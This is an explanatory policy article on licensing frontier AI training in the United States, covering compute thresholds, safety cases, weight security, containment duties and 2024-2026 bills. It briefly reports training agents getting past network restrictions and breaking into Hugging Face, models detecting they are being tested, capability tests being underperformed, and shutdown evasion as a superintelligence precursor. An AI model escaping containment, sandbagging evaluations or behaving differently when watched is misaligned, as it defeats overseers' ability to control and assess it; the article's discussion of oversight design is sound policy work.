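# Licensing the training of frontier AI: legal basis, safety conditions and constitutional limits

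## What a license to train is

A license to train is permission from the state to train an AI model above a certain size, under a law that forbids such training without it. The state grants the license on condition that the developer meets safety duties, and can revoke it. Researchers, company heads and senators in the United States have debated the idea since 2023, usually by comparing it to licensing in aviation, drug manufacturing, power generation and banking, where governments already require permits. The proposals concern only the largest models of a handful of companies.

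### Models, training runs and FLOP

The model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets them. The computer works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next fragment and adjusting the weights slightly after each error. Developers then usually train the model further on particular skills. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights, the code and suitable hardware can run the model for far less than it cost to train.

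A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds that such a model "could" have capabilities dangerous to public safety. It uses "could" because many of the rules it proposes would apply before anyone knows whether a model has those capabilities.

Lawmakers therefore need a way to identify these models before they exist, and they usually do it by counting the arithmetic operations used in training, or FLOP (floating-point operations). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. The most common threshold in law and in bills, 10²⁶ FLOP, is five times the GPT-4 figure. Belfield concedes that regulating by capabilities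 and risks would be more direct than using this proxy, but people often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Better data and algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so the threshold gradually starts to miss dangerous models, while cheaper computing pushes harmless ones over it.

After a training run ends, the company usually tests the model internally before releasing it. Staff and paid testers try the model, and the company may also use it for its own projects. The company then releases the model either as a service on computers it controls or by publishing the weights, which is irreversible.

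### The five parts of a license

A license to train has five parts. The first is a general prohibition on training above the threshold. The second is an exception, which officials grant to a named applicant. The third is the set of published criteria they use to decide, such as whether the applicant can protect the weights from theft. The fourth is a set of conditions that bind the holder for as long as the license runs. The fifth is a sanction, which may include a fine but must include loss of the license, since otherwise the permission would be permanent. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham suggested an agency "that issues licenses and takes them away", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed, as Gorrell reported in *Sam Altman Suggests AI Licensing Regime In Senate AI Hearing*.

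People often use the word for things that lack one or more of these parts. Under a duty of notification, a developer must tell the government about a run and may then go ahead. Under registration, an office also lists everyone who files the right papers, without judging them. The framework that Senator Blumenthal's office published with Senator Josh Hawley in September 2023 uses the language of both registration and licensing. Under the heading of a "licensing regime", it would require companies to "register" with an oversight body. Only the conditions and the audits of "companies seeking licenses" suggest that the body could turn anyone away.

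Product certification can contain all five parts, but it applies to a finished product and controls its sale. Liability rules don't require developers to get approval first. A court orders the developer to pay after someone has been harmed, and the prospect of paying should make developers careful.

A ban, unlike a license, prohibits without exception. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for one in September 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their bill would permanently forbid all companies, however careful, to develop or deploy "superintelligence". A pause is a ban with an end date, and it too treats careful and careless developers alike. A person can support licensing and reject a pause, as Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, did at a Senate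 Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2023. He said, "I think we need a licensing regime," and later called a verifiable international pause close to impossible.

### Company or run, development or deployment

The state can license the company or each training run, and Anderljung and colleagues leave that choice open in a footnote. Banks hold their licenses as institutions. The supervisor examines the bank, which then makes loans without seeking approval for each one. Each rocket launch, by contrast, needs its own approval, and Belfield cites launches as a precedent for approving particular frontier training runs in advance.

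For AI, a company license would depend on lasting features such as security, staff and record-keeping, while a license for a single run would depend on the plan for that run. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal that borrows from American aircraft certification, calls the license for a run a Training Authorization. It would specify the model's details, a timetable and estimates of how capabilities will grow during the run, and would confirm that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.

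Licensing each training run lets officials oversee the source of the danger more directly than licensing firms does, but it requires more decisions and more waiting. The workload may be manageable, since Belfield estimated in 2024 that five to ten companies worldwide each do one or two frontier runs a year, which would mean at most twenty applications annually. But the law would also need a rule for further training of an existing model, since fine-tuning can add capabilities that the original run did not produce. Commentary on the 2023 framework tended not to distinguish between licensing systems and licensing firms. For example, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quoted its director on the need "to license AI software" and in the next sentence wrote about licensing firms.

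A development license is permission to train a model, and a deployment license is permission to release or use it. Deployment licenses are more familiar: a drug company may develop a compound for years but needs approval to sell it. Anderljung and colleagues start with deployment licenses and treat development licenses as a possible addition. *Certified Safe* describes a scheme that requires approval for both training and deployment.

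If a statute defines "deployment" as release to the public, a company could train a model under a training license and then run it inside its own business indefinitely without applying for a deployment license. *Certified Safe* puts this kind of unsanctioned deployment first in its list of challenges.

### Three borderline cases

A law might require developers to notify the state of a planned training run and wait 30 days, after which they may train unless officials have objected. If an objection makes the run unlawful, and officials must base it on safety criteria, this is a license granted by default. American drug law once set a similar deadline. The 1938 statute gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to deny a new drug, as *Certified Safe* recounts, and Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

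The review deadline matters most when the office is short of staff. An overworked office delays every run if training requires its approval, but lets every run proceed if training can start unless officials object in time. The scheme would no longer be a license if officials could only comment on a run, since that would be notification with a waiting period. It would also stop being a license if officials lost all power over the run on day 31, since that would be a one-off clearance that they couldn't revoke.

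A "voluntary" review that no company dares refuse is harder to classify, but it is not a license, because no law generally prohibits training without it. A company that skipped the review might break a promise, but it would not break the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already work voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In September 2026 the heads of six companies also signed an accord with President Trump that relies on internal and external auditors. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes that accord as voluntary too.

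If everyone in the industry knows that companies will lose their government contracts if they refuse a voluntary review, the review works much like a license, but without published criteria or a formal denial that a company could challenge in court. Whether it is lawful depends on what officials threatened and under what authority, not on whether the review is called voluntary.

In the third case the auditor holds the license. A discussion draft of June 2026 would have required large frontier developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, a Commerce Department official could license the organizations that assess AI companies. Under either proposal, the developer could begin a training run whenever it liked and would answer later for what the auditor found. The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend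 development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but training would be lawful until the secretary did so. If a law instead barred any run from beginning until a licensed auditor had approved it, the developer would need permission to train, and a private firm would be exercising the state's power to grant it.

### The case for acting before release

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues set out most of the argument for control at the training stage. It starts from the claim that dangerous capabilities arise during training and that nobody can reliably predict them. As evidence, they cite skills, from modular arithmetic to answering questions in Farsi, that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute how real those jumps are.

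The next premise is that weights can be leaked or stolen before release. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Because Meta had already shared the weights outside the company, the leak shows how fast copies spread but is weaker evidence of how easily a spy could steal them. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a developer can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders.

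Companies also use models before releasing them, and some models may never go on sale. A developer might instead keep a model in-house and sell the inventions it produces. Finally, harm can arise during training, because a model that practices with a web browser or a command line can act on real systems as it learns. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past network restrictions. This is evidence that a run can reach systems outside the laboratory, though not that this one did damage there.

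If all four premises hold, a check at release comes too late to prevent part of the danger, and a fine cannot recover a copied file. But the case for licensing training also requires that officials can learn something useful from an application before the run starts. The argument partly undermines this premise, because if nobody can predict a model's capabilities, officials cannot assess them from an application. The criteria for a training license would therefore have to deal mostly with the developer's precautions. Anderljung and colleagues suggest protection against theft, registers of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each run.

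A state could impose those duties by ordinary regulation, with inspectors and fines. Requiring permission as well makes sense only where a single failure would do such great or lasting harm that punishing it afterwards would not be enough. Anderljung and colleagues likewise reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and they thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023.

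An opponent can reply that a model harms no one until someone uses it, and that the same model can write a company's newsletter or a propagandist's leaflets. Anderljung and colleagues grant much of this, writing that whether an output is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that developers cannot see. The opponent concludes that the law should pursue fraudsters and poisoners, and leave alone both training and the useful things that come of it.

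That reply is strong where the wrongdoer is a customer whom the developer can cut off and the police can find. It is much weaker against theft, because neither the developer nor the police can stop a foreign intelligence service that has stolen a copy. It does not address the developer's internal use of a model, which is still use, though outsiders cannot see it. And when a model acts on real systems during training, it is being used while it is still being made.

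Existing law sometimes intervenes this early. Anderljung and colleagues cite experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate for test flights, and the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to register and undergo security assessments and inspections. Storing a pathogen, like training a model, does no harm in itself, but officials know which pathogen is being stored. For a model that does not exist yet, they have only a plan and a count of operations. *Certified Safe* lists among its five major challenges that a compute threshold may fail to filter out safe models. This problem seems a better argument against licensing training than the claim that only use does harm.

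### Origins in 2023, and since

Matheny's testimony of April 2023 already had the main elements: controls on the models, the computing power behind them and the sharing of finished weights, with theft as a central worry. A month later Altman proposed a federal agency to license and audit the most capable models, with smaller open-source projects exempt. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published on the commentary site Understanding AI, objected that the plan was not ready. Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, then worked out the options in detail and warned that regulation can entrench the leading companies.

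Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The bill that he and Hawley eventually introduced, in 2025, would require less than a license to train. Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in government testing before deployment, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Altman had moved further from licensing by the time he returned to the Senate in May 2025, when he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*).

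In September 2026 Altman and other company heads called for a slower pace, and in November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts new bills on frontier safety but calls their scope and timing uncertain while a Republican holds the White House. By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted a license to train.

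## The safety duties a license could carry

An application for a training license mostly covers the developer's plans and precautions. Under *Certified Safe*, a board of officials and independent experts would check them before granting the Training Authorization.

Belfield would reach the same point gradually. Companies would at first only notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would have to assess its risks, and eventually they might need approval for it.

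### Security of the weights

The developer must show the licensing office where it will keep the weights, who can reach them and what kind of attacker its defenses can stop. It must do this before the training run begins, because a thief can use an unfinished model. *Certified Safe* would let officials certify a data center for one run or clear it in advance for models up to a certain security level. The same duty would cover staff credentials and the code that interacts with the model. Belfield points out that companies may need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to withstand attacks by a foreign state.

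Theft is hard to notice, since the owner of a copied file still has the original. Officials would therefore have to treat security lapses, such as a copy not recorded in the log or a hired team of testers getting through the defenses, as breaches of the license.

Partly for this reason, Anthropic recently postponed the start of pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from text) for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It wanted better protection of the weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend, and said it would wait longer if the improvements were insufficient by January. Under a license, officials would make that judgment instead of the company.

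### A safety case before the run

A risk assessment lists what could go wrong and judges how likely and how serious each event would be. A safety case goes further. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces it to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well, including training. The developer commits to a claim, such as "no agent in this run can reach the internet", and supports it with reasons and evidence. Reviewers can then challenge individual steps of the argument.

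In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring "structured safety documentation" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. This requirement is weaker than a demand for safety cases, which OpenAI calls a goal it is working toward. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

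OpenAI's guidelines suggest how a review could work. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, someone from another team writes a dissent report looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a newly discovered flaw undermines the case. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, whereas a license would give a veto to an official who has no stake in the model.

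A training license would also make the legal duty to assess risk apply earlier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, applies its risk assessment to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's head, Amodei, outlined legislation that would add an assessment at the start of training.

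A developer would breach this duty by submitting false evidence, or by changing the run without telling officials that the argument no longer holds. Inspectors can catch an unreported change by comparing the run with the plan, but invented test results are harder to catch.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover expects that reviewers would make unprincipled judgments under great pressure to let progress continue, and that companies would carry on as before with a stamp of approval. The scheme Westover criticizes blocks deployment, which Westover says may also be too late. A training license would apply earlier, but developers still wouldn't know how to make a compelling safety case.

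The scientific problem does seem smaller for training, though, because the safety case only has to show that the weights stay where they are and that nothing the model does during training affects the outside world. It doesn't have to show that the model will behave well with millions of users. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which it will operate, but doubts that this method works for advanced AI. In a sealed data center, the developer at least controls those conditions, but it can still misjudge the boundary, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

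### Capability tests during the run

Developers can save a working copy of a model, called a checkpoint, at any point in training and test it. Under *Certified Safe*, the application would include forecasts of test scores at several checkpoints, each with a tolerance range. If a result fell outside its range, the developer would have to revise its later forecasts. If the new forecasts were much higher, the developer would have to tighten security, and in extreme cases the board could stop the run. The report's example is a model that matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and will probably improve much further.

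Requiring a developer to forecast a model's capabilities partly answers the objection that nobody can predict them. Even a wrong forecast is useful, because officials learn from the error that the developer understands the training run less well than it claimed. The developer also has reasons to forecast honestly, because it pays for unnecessary precautions if it overestimates the capabilities and risks a pause if it underestimates them. However, the usual forecasting methods predict a model's general performance much better than the sudden appearance of a particular skill.

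A developer can get low scores on a test for a dangerous skill by not bringing out the model's full abilities, which is a less obvious breach than skipping the test. The tests should therefore include extra training aimed at that skill, and officials should be able to repeat them. A newer problem is that models sometimes detect that they are being tested. OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track this and set levels at which it blocks the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

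METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the companies' existing policies already include testing during training and conditions for halting development. Officials would add a testing schedule that a company cannot change by itself.

### Containment and the ability to stop

A license could require the developer to show, before the training run, that it can confine the model and stop the computation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that after the Hugging Face incident, the company concluded it should train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI runs them in restricted software environments on isolated virtual machines, cuts the whole cluster off from the internet, and has its strongest models try to break out.

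The duty to stop is unusually easy to quantify. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An inspector could set off a test alert and time the response. OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

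Up to an hour may therefore pass before anyone stops the model. That is fast for a human team, but software can send thousands of requests a minute, so the duty to stop cannot replace containment.

### Incidents, evaluators and insurance

A license could require a company to notify officials of an incident within a day or so and later give a full account of what happened, which safeguards failed and who was affected. Amodei would have companies publish serious incidents, and OpenAI's guidelines call for prompt notice to affected outsiders and for public findings once an investigation ends. From company reports alone, officials could not tell a company that hides its incidents from one that has none. They would need other sources, such as complaints from victims, employees with legal protection, and logs that nobody can alter afterwards. OpenAI recommends storing agents' records in such logs.

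Evaluators on site could read those logs. Amodei proposes independent evaluators with access close to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. The developer would show them its safeguards in operation throughout the run, and they would report to the licensing office. Refusing them entry would be an obvious breach, but leaving them out of important meetings would be harder to detect, and evaluators who depend on the company for their next contract may not complain. The American nuclear regulator avoids this dependence by paying the inspectors it stations at power plants.

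Financial cover is the simplest duty to check. The developer files an insurance policy or a bond with its application, and the insurer tells officials if the cover lapses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear operators carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site and share the cost of larger accidents through a common pool. American rocket launch licenses require insurance based on the largest loss that officials consider probable. Officials can estimate where rocket debris will fall, but they have no comparable record for training runs, so any sum would be close to a guess. Insurance also cannot cover a catastrophe whose losses exceed the insurer's resources. Mynavi News reports that Amodei would keep ordinary civil liability, so a company that followed the rules would still pay for damage caused by its carelessness.

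### Permission in stages

American law has long required a construction permit to build a nuclear plant and a separate operating license to run it. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), labor unions challenged the permit for a reactor near Detroit because the Atomic Energy Commission had allowed construction while safety questions about the new design were still open. The Supreme Court upheld the permit. It held that, at the construction stage, the commission needed only reasonable assurance that such a reactor could operate safely at the site, and could leave the definitive safety finding until it decided on the operating license.

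The unions feared that officials would never refuse to license a plant after so much money had been spent building it. The Court answered that the company was building at its own risk and that the commission could not give any weight to the investment. Justice Douglas, in dissent, thought that after such spending the momentum would favor the applicant. The commission later licensed the plant, and part of its fuel melted in 1966.

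The case shows how a licensing system can allow a technology before anyone can prove it safe. Officials could grant a training permit on reasonable assurance that the run will be safe, then require a stricter finding before the developer uses the model. But a half-built reactor contains no fuel and cannot melt down, whereas a half-trained model already works. Someone can copy it, and it may be operating tools during reinforcement learning. Officials therefore need to address theft and containment before they permit training.

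Permission to test drugs on people comes in smaller steps. A company applies to the Food and Drug Administration before giving a new drug to people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The company usually tests the drug first on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds and finally on thousands. Results from each group help officials judge the risk to the next.

Drug trials can proceed in phases because the compound stays the same throughout. A model changes during training, so a checkpoint's good behavior in the first month is weak evidence of how the finished model will behave. Volunteers in a drug trial have also agreed to the risk, unlike the people an escaped model would harm. Drug trials are slow, too. *Certified Safe* notes that a single phase can last from a few months to four years, compared with several months for a training run, and proposes that developers and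 officials plan the deployment tests during training.

The drug-approval approach fits better after training, when one finished model reaches more and more people. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release.

### A worked training run

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips, each performing an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run takes 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days. It passes the common threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 29 days. Suppose also that officials require a test at each quarter of the run, and that the last quarter is reinforcement learning.

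| Day | Operations so far | What falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 0 | Notice of the planned run, safety case, proof of site security, trial shutdown, insurance, approval |
| 22 | 0.75 × 10²⁶ | First capability test against the forecast |
| 29 | 1 × 10²⁶ | Nothing new, if the law counts planned operations |
| 43 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Second test |
| 65 | 2.25 × 10²⁶ | Third test, and an updated safety case before reinforcement learning |
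| 87 | 3 × 10²⁶ | Final tests, and an application to use the model internally |

Incident reporting and access for evaluators apply on every day of the run.

The entry for day 29 shows why the law has to count planned operations. If the duties began only when a run crossed the threshold, the company could train for a month without securing the weights. Counting planned operations gives the company a reason to understate its plans, but on a cluster this size the understatement would soon become apparent. A run declared at 9 × 10²⁵ operations should finish on day 26. If the same job is still using all the chips on day 30, it has passed 10²⁶.

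A license would do better to schedule tests by date or by share of the run, with one at the end, than by growth in computation. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests at least once per doubling of effective training computation, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. If we count plain operations from 2 × 10²⁵, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, those tests would fall on days 6, 12, 23 and 46, and the next on day 93, after the run had ended. Nearly half of the run, and all of the reinforcement learning, would come after the last test.

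Stopping a training run of this size for an hour over a false alarm lengthens it by about 0.05%, so a developer can't plausibly say it had no time to check. But it would resist a stop of several weeks, which would leave 100,000 chips idle.

Amodei's outline would add a wait of about 60 to 90 days after the training run, during which a developer could not use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Officials could extend the wait. Without an extension, it would end between day 147 and day 177 in this example. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day version, which would end on day 101.

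### How compute thresholds age

The illustrative run would have been exceptional in 2023 but not by 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that the computation used for training had grown more than fourfold a year. At that rate, frontier runs would grow from 2 × 10²⁵ operations in March 2023 to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ by March 2026, thirteen times the threshold. This is an extrapolation, because developers seldom publish the real figures.

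Meanwhile, smaller training runs have produced more capable models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming in DeepSeek's own tests. Judging by the size of its base model and training data, R1 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, around a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold, so a training license set at that threshold would not have covered it.

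Because of these trends, a threshold probably can't keep both the workload small and the level of danger constant for long. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it continues to affect only a few systems. But a legislature that wanted to keep covering the same capabilities would have to lower it, and the number of applicants would then grow quickly.

In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards under which developers would show adequate safeguards before crossing set levels of capability. Its preferred measure of capability is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and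 miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values. A licensing office could still use planned training operations to decide who must apply and tested capabilities to decide how strict the conditions are.

### Whether officials can judge an application

Neel Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), doubt that a licensing regime is feasible. Regulators lack both agreed standards for a safe model and the expertise to judge whether an applicant meets them. Such a regulator might approve everything or delay everything, and either way the public would learn little about safety from the license.

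The usual reply is that duties can begin as broad principles and become specific rules later. American aviation rules are now so specific that they require a twin-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at a certain stage of takeoff, and its emergency lights to work for ten minutes. *Certified Safe* suggests that the first requirements for AI models could mostly set broad objectives while officials have little experience, with more exact ones to follow.

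The reply is flawed because a principle such as "contain the model adequately" takes more expertise to apply than a rule, since someone has to decide what is adequate. Officials would have to rely most on their own judgment in the early years, before they had built up expertise. It seems better to start with fixed rules wherever the industry already has a workable practice, such as training without live internet access, tamper-proof logs and time limits for responding to alerts. A small office could enforce those rules. Principles would then govern only the safety case and the meaning of the capability tests, where Guha and colleagues' objection remains strong.

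AI developers may agree on standards before any license exists. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. If a licensing office simply adopted that body's standards, applicants would be held to standards they had written themselves.

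## How American bills would make permission conditional

Members of Congress have put forward five main proposals for controlling frontier models since late 2024. Only the most drastic, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, might require a license to train, and press accounts disagree about whether it would. The other four would control the release of a model or let officials intervene once they find a danger. Congress had enacted none of the five by early December 2026.

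### A veto over release

In December 2024 a bipartisan group led by Senator Mitt Romney introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would have required a developer to run an evaluation designed by a new Commerce Department office, submit the results and give written notice before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The office could then have taken up to 90 days to review the model, and could have forbidden its release if the developer had done too little to guard against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

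Under the bill, a developer could have released a model unless the office prohibited it. The office did not have to begin a review, and the bill did not expressly make the developer wait during one. The commerce secretary could have issued regulations on timing, but without them a company could have published a model's weights the day after giving notice. Anyone could then have downloaded the weights while officials spent 90 days deciding whether to forbid their release.

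Some of the duties did apply to training. Developers would have had to follow federal standards for adversarial testing during development and for protecting the weights. Owners would have had to report any data center able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach the threshold in twelve days at full speed. But the bill covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", so a company that kept a model for its own staff could have argued that the developer's duties did not apply.

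S. 5616 had three of the five parts of a license: criteria, duties and a sanction. It had no general prohibition, and it gave developers no permission that officials could later revoke. The bill expired when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

The draft that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026 seems to take the same form. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report that the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also owe a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Like liability rules, this duty would not require developers to get permission. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about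 how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

### Cooperation as the price of release

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let developers release a model only if they joined a testing program at the Energy Department and handed over the materials it needed, which could include code, training data and weights. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary could change the threshold of 10²⁶ operations only with Congress's approval, according to the bill-tracking site CongressDocket.

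The department would test the model and write a report, but the bill does not require the model to pass, so a developer that had cooperated fully could release a model that had failed every test. The secretary might still hold up a release by asking for more material, because a developer that refused would no longer be in compliance. The bill sets no criteria for a safe model, so officials could use this leverage against a harmless model as easily as a dangerous one.

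The duty to cooperate applies to anyone who takes steps to start a training run, because the bill counts them as a developer. A company could therefore face daily fines for withholding the weights of a model it never released, but it could still train without permission. S. 2938 would instead require the secretary to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. The program would also draw up options for controlling superintelligence, up to nationalization.

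### Registration, audits and emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires large developers to register, not to obtain a license to train. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, and the fine for not filing is $10,000 a day. The statement only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and officials cannot reject it on the ground that the company is careless. A company's first statement is due 90 days after it qualifies as a large developer, so a newcomer could start and finish the 87-day training run in the earlier example before filing anything.

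The other duties depend on the company's size. A large developer, with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. A very large developer, with revenues above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, must also hire one of the licensed auditors. The auditor reports at least every six months on whether the company's precautions are adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

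Because a company must meet both the revenue and the spending test, some of the most worrying developers might escape the heavier duties. A laboratory could raise $20 billion, train a frontier model for its own research and sell nothing. It would count as neither large nor very large because it had no revenue. It would have to report serious incidents but would not need a safety framework, audit or disclosure statement.

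The commerce secretary could still order that laboratory to suspend or restrict development, release or internal use over an "imminent catastrophic risk." According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

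The power may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending". Read literally, the definition covers a material risk that exists today even if the harm is years away, though a judge might well read "imminent" more narrowly.

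An emergency order can also set conditions. For example, the secretary could suspend a company's run until particular safeguards were in place, which would work much like a temporary license for that company. But a license applicant has the burden of persuading officials, while under the FRONTIER Act the secretary has to find the danger first. Officials would depend heavily on auditors to warn them, and the bill gives an auditor up to 72 hours to refer an imminent risk.

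### A pause, then approval

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September 2026, as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations, which the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. That is half the estimated training compute of GPT-4, and the cluster in the earlier example would pass it in under three days. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a model above the threshold, or deploy one that was not yet released. These bans would last until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules.

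Press accounts differ on what follows the pause. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, writes that the department would issue credentials for any work on advanced AI. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, fits either account, since it promises "model review processes" for safe "development and deployment".

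The Los Angeles Times's narrower reading seems safer, because Wilkins says only that the bill would "functionally" create a permitting process, which sounds like his inference from the department's broad powers. If Wilkins is right, the bill would have all five parts of a license to train once the department had published its criteria. Under the Times's reading, the bill would create a license to deploy, and a company could resume training after the pause as long as it followed the department's rules.

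In either case, the permanent ban would forbid systems that surpass human cognitive abilities across most fields or could disempower humanity. According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, it would also cover systems that show precursors of superintelligence, including the ability to evade shutdown or carry out unauthorized cyberattacks. Given the Hugging Face break-in, this might already cover existing models. In the sponsors' summary, however, the department would supervise the removal of such capabilities, which implies that the developer could keep the rest of the model.

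### The proposals side by side

| | S. 5616 | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Most advanced capabilities | 10²⁵ operations; separate ban on superintelligence |
| Who decides | Commerce Department office | Energy Department tests, but approves nothing | Commerce secretary | Federal government, details unsettled | New AI department |
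| Does silence mean yes? | Yes | Yes, if the developer cooperates | Yes | Unclear | No during the pause, nor for deployment afterwards |
| Stage controlled | Release | Release | Any stage, by emergency order | Release | Training and release during the pause; at least release afterwards |
| Main duties | Testing, security, notice | Testing, handing over materials | Filing, safety framework, audits, incident reports | Duty of care | Safety rules still to be written |
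| Sanction | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | At least $1 million a day | Up to $10 million a day; criminal penalties for willful breach of an order | Unpublished | Dissolution; up to 20 years in prison; 10-year industry bans |
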